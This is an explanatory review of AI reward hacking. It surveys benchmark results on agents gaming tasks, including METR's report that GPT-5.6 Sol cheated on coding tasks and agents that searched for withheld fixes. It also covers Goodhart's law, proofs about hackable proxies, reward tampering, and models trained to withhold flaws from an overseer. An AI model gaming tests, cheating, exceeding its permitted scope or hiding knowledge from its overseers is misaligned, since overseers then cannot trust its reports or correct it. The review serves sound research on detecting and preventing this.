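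Greater ability also explains some of the increase. Before reasoning training, models often made so little progress on the data-entry task that they had no opportunity to game it. After it, they more often wrote that they could score well without knowing what the missing task was. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier models had failed to notice this or had noticed but not written it down.

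They also varied how long each model reasoned before acting. More reasoning should increase gaming if it comes from deliberate planning, but might reduce it if gaming is closer to a reflex, since the model would have a chance to reconsider. For some models the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens (short pieces of text) and the high setting 16,000. All six models gamed more at the high setting, though for three of them the error bars overlapped.

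Results varied widely around this average. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales setting, the Claude models gamed less when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more. Overall, the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot. A planner that optimized only for the score would probably show a steadier pattern, because more reasoning would help it find and carry out whatever scored best. These models seem to weigh the score against other considerations, which differ by model.

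Explicitly prohibiting the relevant exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. The prohibitions brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but made less difference in the programming settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because developers would not know every possible exploit and so could not write prohibitions this specific. The prohibitions would then leave gaps like those that lead agents to the nearest unblocked strategy.

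### Capable models that rarely take shortcuts

On a simple version of the argument about capable planners, the best models should game the most. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides data for checking this. It gives 13 models long tasks such as cleaning data, investigating faults from logs and speeding up code. Every task has an honest solution. One program checks the finished work against hidden data. Another searches the record of the run for six kinds of gaming, such as skipping a required step, so a run can produce correct work and still count as gaming.

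| Model | Tasks completed | Gaming, standard tasks | Gaming, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
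| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Capability alone does not make models game tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and never gamed a standard one, while o3 completed almost as many and gamed 11.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 23 times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two completed about the same share of tasks.

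Ability may still contribute to gaming, since the three models that completed the fewest tasks all had gaming rates below 1%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks and gaming them is weak, at about 0.26. Without the two Claude 4.5 models, it rises to about 0.61. Ability may make gaming more likely unless something in a model's training discourages it. Thirteen models from four companies are too few to establish this, especially since the exclusion was chosen after looking at the results.

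DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples of good answers, had a gaming rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but was trained by reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test, because the two training processes also differed in other ways. At each of the four companies, the models that relied more on reasoning training gamed more. Anthropic's comparison is the least convincing because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company may have learned to discourage gaming in the meantime.

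The hard tasks had more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but the same opportunities for gaming. Honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models gamed more on these tasks, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were small enough to be due to chance. Models also gamed more on longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at chains of five. The fifth task is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent never sees.

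Thaman says the benchmark contains no planted exploits, only weaknesses that are common in published tests of agents. This makes it a better test of discovery than the eight settings above. But the program that looks for gaming uses fixed rules based on known exploits, so it is most likely to miss methods that nobody anticipated. Thaman read 50 runs that the program had passed and found no gaming. That is reassuring, but a sample of 50 could contain no cases even if about 5% of such runs involved gaming, and most of the rates in the table are not much higher than that.

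Closing some of the weaknesses reduced gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, averaged over all models and tasks, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The models evidently did not need the shortcuts for most of this work.

A low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model than the one above with a rate of zero, took them in 71.1% of matched runs with one kind of agent software and 67.0% with another. The two benchmarks use different tasks and define gaming differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they differ too much for either to describe how Claude models behave in general.

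*BAITBENCH* also examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that involved gaming. In 291 of them the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway. The agent had therefore noticed what it was doing in 404 runs. In many of the others it may have used a shortcut without recognising it as one, much as the evolved circuits did.

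### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found how much gaming can distort a measurement. METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

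METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimated horizon depends on how those attempts count:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
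| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR leaves out the four tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond the horizon if cheating counts as failure, within it if cheating counts as success, and exactly on it if those tasks are left out.

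METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's abilities, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR believes, based on other test results and the general trend, that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Transformer notes that under the usual rule the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

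These tasks provide better evidence of discovery than most of the benchmarks, because METR designed them to measure programming ability and had no reason to plant shortcuts. METR's total combines exploits of bugs in the test environment, which its designers had very likely missed, with strategies that the task forbids, which somebody had already thought of, so it is not a count of unanticipated means. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

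In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat earlier cases that METR reported as examples from particular tasks and agent software, and warn against using them to estimate how common cheating is. The same caution applies to the cases in this section.

In 2026, agents also exceeded their permitted scope outside such tests, including in incidents at OpenAI, which shared them with METR. METR is somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because that suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

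### Search or habit

These models may be searching for whatever will raise their scores and using unintended means when they find them, as Yudkowsky's planner would. If so, more capable models will keep finding shortcuts that nobody removed. Alternatively, training may have rewarded certain shortcuts that the models now repeat, in which case developers could largely prevent the behavior by removing shortcuts from the training tasks.

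Çağatan and Zhao lean towards the first explanation. They conclude from their puzzles that reward hacking is a structural consequence of capable models optimising proxies, not an artefact of particular training choices. This doesn't fit very well with their own account, in which the trained models had searched too little.

Gui (2026) argues for the second explanation in *Coding or Cheating?*. Gui gave nine models 20 real repair tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs for each. Gui removed the developers' published fixes from the test environment and cut off the internet, so the models could not obtain them. Nearly every model still looked for the fixes in at least some of its runs. The models typically began with honest work and started searching when that work stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui's system flagged on only one task, probably for an ordinary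 part of the repair.

Gui concludes that the behaviour is a "learned shortcut", not a sign of intelligence. On this account, models trained on tasks where the answer was sometimes left within reach, so looking for it earned a reward, and they now look for it even when it isn't there. The models' similar searches support this, as does the result for Claude Opus 4.8, because every model had the same tools and instructions.

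None of this rules out search. A planner that does not know whether the answer is available has good reason to look, since looking takes little effort and finding the answer would solve the task. We would therefore expect such a planner to make failed attempts in a sealed environment, just as a model acting from habit would. The models may also behave alike because they were all trained on text describing the same trick. People had been publishing reports of it since 2025, and a model that learned it from text would not need to be rewarded for it in training or discover it independently.

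Gui also reports that attempts were rare on easy tasks, but both explanations predict this. Suppose a shortcut works 70% of the time, while honest work succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. A planner that cares only about success will work honestly on the easy tasks and try the shortcut on the hard ones. A model that learns from reward will acquire the same pattern, because the shortcut only earned it something extra when honest work usually failed. (Gui's measure of difficulty is also imperfect. It is the variation in a model's score between attempts, which is low for tasks that a model always solves but also for those it always fails.)

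*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science questions that models answer correctly without deriving the answer, offers a conjecture about how training could encourage such shortcuts even if nobody left an answer within reach. If a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model that gives up scores 0, while a model that guesses and then checks its guess scores *g* on average, where *g* is the probability that this produces the right answer. Since *g* is above 0, training favours guessing over giving up, and a correct answer receives the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it.

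This conjecture falls between the two explanations. Training would teach the model to keep trying other routes when the honest one fails, rather than teach it any particular shortcut. The results from the four pairs of models fit such a mixture. The large increase in the coding settings suggests that the models repeat specific habits, while the smaller increase in unrelated settings suggests that they also acquire a more general tendency. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot determine how much each contributes because they lack access to the leading models' training environments.

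### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers would have to control the training themselves to tell the two explanations apart. They could start with several copies of one model. Some would get no reasoning training, others would train on tasks after the researchers had removed every shortcut they could find, and the rest would train on the same tasks with the shortcuts left in. The researchers would then test all the copies on new tasks containing a kind of shortcut that appeared in neither set of training tasks and that nobody had written about, so that no copy could have learned about it in training.

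| Training | Gaming predicted if models search for what works | Gaming predicted if models repeat learned shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | Low | Low |
| Tasks without shortcuts | High | Low |
| Tasks with shortcuts | High | High, if the habit carries over to new shortcuts |

The middle row matters most, because a model that has never been rewarded for a shortcut but takes a new one as soon as it becomes useful cannot be repeating a habit. The researchers would need to compare copies of the model that were about equally good at honest work, because a copy that can't get far enough into a task has no chance to game it.

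Removing every shortcut from the training tasks would be difficult, because the researchers would be working from a fixed list they wrote themselves. The copies in the middle row would learn from any shortcuts the researchers missed, and the result would look more like search than it should. The researchers could reduce this problem by reading the highest-scoring training runs and discarding any that used an unintended means.

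Another test would be whether a model stops looking once it has clear evidence that a shortcut no longer works. The man who wanted chocolate put his car keys back when he heard that the supermarket had none. A model that searches for what works should stop too, whereas one acting from habit would continue for a while. Gui's sealed environment would suit this test if the instructions truthfully stated that the answer was not there.

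Neither test measures which shortcuts a model found but decided not to use. The researchers could check this by asking a copy of the model to list every way of getting a high score on a task, including ways the task's designers would not want. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of zero would be evidence of restraint if the model could name shortcuts it never took, but if it could name none, it might just not have noticed any.

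### How good the evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, including reward hacking. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, covered that property fully, and produced findings likely to hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible".

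That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues based it on two studies, which agreed that models can progress from simple gaming to tampering with their own reward. Gaming was uncommon in both, and neither showed that it arises under natural conditions. No study of any of the eight properties scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so an unbiased selection might have provided weaker evidence.

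The review covers models only up to mid-2025 and does not assess the studies described above, which would answer some of its objections. Thaman's benchmark includes weaknesses that occur in real tests of agents, and METR found cheating on tasks not designed to provoke it. But several of the eight settings are plainly artificial, and their creators say they accepted some loss of realism to make the experiments easier to run.

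All of these researchers still chose the tasks they gave models and then looked for gaming. None of them counted how often agents pass tests by unintended means in the everyday work people give them, which is the rate that matters most for the strong thesis. The records that would show this rate belong mostly to AI developers and their customers.

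## Goals set through a measured sign of success, 2001–2026

Designers often reward a sign of success because they can't measure success directly, as when developers reward a coding agent for passing tests. In doing so, they assume that only success will produce the sign.

### Happiness learned from faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed giving machines an emotion, love for all humans, instead of laws like Isaac Asimov's. He doubted that laws could control a very intelligent machine, because they are ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes. In his design, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine, which would learn whatever behaviour made people happy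 by that measure. Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and that no such picture would fool the recogniser. He also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored his 2004 revision, in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises.

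Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that labelled examples don't determine a concept. He retells a story, which he admits may be untrue, about an army program trained to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It sorted new photographs from the same collection perfectly but did no better than chance on the army's own. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a set of smiles, frowns, cats and cars doesn't determine whether a molecular smiley counts as a smile. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. An enormous number of these divisions fit any realistic set of examples, so which one a program learns depends on the learning method's built-in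 preferences.

Hibbard's confidence has proved largely justified for ordinary images, since current models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person. But a planner rewarded through a recogniser would look for the inputs that score highest. Those could include some that ordinary testing misses, like the altered images that fool image-recognition programs.

Yudkowsky's better objection holds even if the recogniser labels every human face exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, as Hibbard intended, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it could instead wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

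Yudkowsky also dismissed the 2004 revision, because the machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" His dismissal is slightly hasty, since people who keep correcting a recogniser may catch cases that nobody thought to label in advance. But the revision makes the programmers' agreement the new sign of success, so it helps only as long as getting real agreement is easier for the machine than faking it.

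### Categories defined by effects

Yudkowsky used the word "poison" to show why examples can't define the boundary of some categories. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots and water aren't, but the rule is hard to find by looking at the substances. A substance is a fatal poison if giving it to a person causes death, which depends on what it does inside the body. A list of a thousand known poisons is therefore a poor guide to a new molecule that kills in a new way.

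A chemist could in principle settle such a case by experiment, but experiment is not enough when the effect itself depends on what people value. Yudkowsky imagines a poison that destroys one kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the victim breathing. Most people would call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous, because they care more about their brains. Happiness is even harder to test for. Whether permanent electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre counts as true happiness depends largely on whether you think it is a good way to live, which no instrument can measure.

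People manage with such categories because borderline cases are rare in ordinary life. A capable planner can make borderline cases common by creating things that the people who labelled the examples did not have in mind.

### A camera on a vault

The difficulty remains even when everyone agrees on what success is. Suppose a planner has to keep a diamond safe in a vault. The owner can't watch the diamond itself, so she rewards the planner if a camera shows it on its stand at dawn. For 1,000 nights, the picture has shown the diamond exactly when the diamond was there. The planner can now choose between two plans, with invented probabilities:

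| Plan | Chance that the picture shows the diamond | Chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens | 0.99 | 0.30 |

If the picture is worth 1 to the planner and anything else is worth 0, the expected utility of each plan is the chance that it produces the picture. The planner hangs the photograph, because 0.99 is more than 0.95.

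The owner's perfect record doesn't protect her. She can use it to estimate P(diamond safe | picture), which is close to 1, but the planner chooses by P(picture | plan). Nobody touched the camera on any of those nights, so the record covers only P(diamond safe | picture, camera untouched). Ten thousand more such nights would give her no evidence about a night when a photograph covers the lens.

Relying on a planner's good record is no safer. A clumsier planner that hung the photograph crookedly, and so got the right picture only 60% of the time, would guard the vault instead. The owner would see years of honest work until the planner's success rate with the photograph rose above 95%, even though its goal had never changed.

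She could add more cameras. If the planner has to fool each one separately, with a 0.99 chance each time, it fools five with probability 0.99^5, or about 0.951, so fooling them is still slightly better than guarding. With a sixth camera the probability drops to 0.941, and guarding becomes the better plan. But this calculation assumes the planner must fool the cameras one at a time. If they all feed one recorder, the planner can replace the recording there, and the number of cameras makes no difference.

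### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A player picked for height alone |
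| Extremal | Very high scores lie where the usual relationship breaks down | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes how the measure relates to the goal | A teacher who raises marks by altering them |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The player in *Embedded Agency* (2019) plays basketball. The cobra story is set in colonial India, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "supposed" event.

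In the regressional case, the measure is the goal plus random error. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores 2 points above average on the measure is, on average, 1 point above average on the goal. Regressional error therefore makes optimising the measure less effective but can't make it backfire, because higher scores still mean more of the goal on average.

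The photograph over the lens is a case of the causal variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, because it sets the measure and leaves its normal causes alone. If we treat the planner as an agent separate from the owner, the case also fits their model of the cobra effect, in which the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that the person in charge had not observed or that had always stayed constant. In this model, an unanticipated means works through a variable missing from someone's diagram. Here that variable is the clear view in front of the lens, which had always stayed constant.

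### When no policy can exploit a proxy

One could hope for a proxy so well made that raising it never lowers the true goal, whatever means the planner uses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that such proxies hardly exist. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π by the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total by the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

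J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, because the unrewarded kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two. If she rewards it only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 by the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though she would rather have the two rooms clean.

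Even the two-room proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 by the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Another that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores only 0.4 by the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem generalises this. A reward is *trivial* if it gives all policies the same score, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, the rewards in an unhackable pair are equivalent unless one of them is trivial, so no useful simplification of the true reward is possible.

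The proof is short for policies that can remember what they did earlier. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Take a policy that is best by both and a policy that is worst by both, and toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. As the weight λ of the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the mixture takes every value from worst to best on each reward. Any other policy π matches the mixture's proxy reward at some weight α and its true reward at some weight β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

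For policies without memory, the proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore ranks policies by how far they lie in one direction, and two rewards with different directions rank some pair of neighbouring policies differently. Such a pair exists in any set of policies that lets the planner adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction, including the set of policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy.

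Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between their scores, so designers can gradually adjust a reward until two policies tie, before any pair reverses order. Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that every finite set has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the original reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line.

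This contrast is a formal version of the problem with closed lists. When designers consider a finite list of plans, some proxy ranks none of them wrongly, but that guarantee is lost when the planner can vary the plans freely. The robot's eight choices are all of its deterministic policies, but a realistic environment could have a finite set too large for anyone to list. The theorem also shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the designers would need to know the true reward to find it.

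Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if the only policies they rank differently are ones that no training would reach. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that its reward doesn't count that. Hackability shows that a harmful improvement exists, but not whether a planner will find it or how much harm it would do.

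Later papers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that hacking should mean only cases where a reasonable proxy leads to true reward below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which a repaired proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the one it ranks best and a trusted reference. A cautious designer cares most about this comparison, because it shows whether optimising leaves her worse off than before.

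*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to a planner whose reward is right but whose model of the world is wrong, as with the simulators that gave perfect scores to impossible aircraft brakes. Large sets of policies again allow exploitation in all but degenerate cases, and for models, even finite sets have no general guarantee against it. But the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the planner looks, within which the loss from exploitation can't exceed a chosen amount.

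### How far to push a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the true goal rises and falls as a system optimises a proxy. Their proxies were *reward models*, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

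They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. The gold score R followed these curves:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

Here *d* is the distance the system has moved from its starting behaviour, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. α sets how much movement raises the gold score, and β sets how strongly further movement reduces that gain. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The subscripts show which method each coefficient belongs to.

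With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. The distance for a given *n* is √(log n − (n − 1)/n). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
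| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it at 60,000, so it is unlikely that the formula fit only because it was flexible. Larger reward models had smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

They attribute the β term mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and an optimiser then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, but in their set-up the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

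Retraining the reward model during optimization resembles Hibbard's idea of relearning happiness as the machine goes along. If developers retrain it *k* times on the way to distance *d*, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of β_RL d log k. More frequent retraining counteracts the loss that β_RL describes, but each further round helps less.

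A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which counts against a simple link between capability and exploitation. But the comparison is small, and Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that are. The smooth decline contrasts with the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found in some simulated environments. A developer who can measure the true goal can stop near the top of a smooth curve, but a sudden change comes without a gradual decline to warn her.

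El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, but the proxy's error is usually small and occasionally gigantic, the highest-scoring answer in a million almost certainly scored highest because of a gigantic error, and its quality is about average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it the *weak* Goodhart's law when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and the *strong* law when it is harmful. The vault would be an example of the strong law, because the plan with the large error also leaves the diamond unguarded.

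Designers who test a system on a thousand cases will probably miss a very large error that occurs once in a million. A planner's use of a means they did not foresee may be an error of this kind.

### Tracing the paths to the reward

Designers can try to remove the planner's reason to interfere with the measure, instead of improving the measure itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers want, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward or with the information that program receives, as in the case of the photograph over the lens. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible present-day case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to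 get more "likes".

They analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows that runs from a decision to a reward. In the vault, there are two such paths:

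- plan → diamond → picture → reward
- plan → lens → picture → reward

The lens lies on a path in the diagram, so the diagram can't rule out that the planner will want to affect it. If the owner could remove the arrow from plan to lens, tampering with the lens would not be an instrumental goal, however capable the planner became. The path doesn't prove that the planner will tamper, because the effect along it may be too weak or in the wrong direction.

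One fix for tampering with the reward program is to make the agent judge future events by its *current* program. The agent then gains nothing by planning to switch to a program that always gives the maximum reward, because the current program gives no credit for those inflated rewards. For tampering with the information, Hibbard returned to the subject in 2012 and suggested computing reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. A planner whose model no longer contains the diamond would then get no reward for a picture of it.

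These results are a real advance over forbidding bad plans one at a time, because they don't require a list of every bad plan. But whoever draws the diagram still has to list the arrows, and Everitt and colleagues say that the diagrams encode assumptions about causes. A proof that an incentive is absent therefore depends on the list of causal connections being complete. A diagram of Bird and Layzell's circuit board would have had no arrow from the nearby computers to the circuit, and the search would still have found a radio.

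### Getting a planner to report what it knows

Hibbard's later suggestion requires access to what the planner's model contains. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of gaining this access *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose the vault's owner trains the planner to answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the planner could learn to be a *direct translator*, which reports what its model represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence.

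| What happened | Picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its stand | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it behind the photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

Translation and simulation give the same answers wherever the owner can judge correctly, so those cases can't teach the planner to prefer translation. If the training data includes a case of the third kind, the owner will label it "yes" and reward simulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that careful, unbiased prediction does not solve the problem, since a system can predict perfectly what people will say about a subject without revealing whether what they say is true.

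Some evidence suggests that language models hold detectable knowledge of what is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and others that found directions in a model's internal activity that track truth. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) reports that in 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared. Simple probes of the middle layers could often still recover the correct answer.

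Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

Such successes may reflect the test models more than the methods. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four earlier kinds of secretive model. Persistent prompting at least partly overcame the secrecy of all four, and further training overcame that of three. Finke and colleagues argue that extracting a secret so easily from one model is little evidence that the same method would work on a more capable one.

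Finke and colleagues built a harder test from 500 pieces of computer code with security flaws. A small model, Qwen-3-8B, acted as the overseer, and a larger one, with 35 billion parameters, inspected the code. Before it was trained to withhold anything, the larger model found 98% of the easy flaws and 71% of the hard ones in the test set, while the overseer found 91% and 8%. The researchers then trained the larger model to report easy flaws and withhold hard ones, as a model might do to hide something without arousing suspicion. This withholding resisted prompting, but further training partly overcame it.

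Even this problem is easier than the vault. The experimenters know every flaw, so they can tell when a method has succeeded, whereas the vault's owner has no correct answers to check against. They also trained the model to conceal something, while a human simulator need not be hiding anything on purpose.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different remedy. Developers train the model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. When the model is in use, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This could work if the model learns that better evaluators get closer to the truth. But it could instead learn that better evaluators look more carefully at the same picture, and then the photograph would still fool the ideal one.

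### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Owners may not need to know what a planner knows if they can tell that the sign was produced in an unusual way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which flags an action when the model's internal processing is abnormal, even if nobody can describe what is wrong. In the vault, a detector would learn the planner's internal processing on ordinary nights when the picture shows the diamond. It would raise an alarm if different processing produced the same picture.

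This approach is especially attractive for unanticipated means because the owner needs only enough examples of the normal mechanism and doesn't have to list the bad ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cautions that researchers must first determine what counts as a single mechanism in a network, and that current methods identify active features instead of mechanisms.

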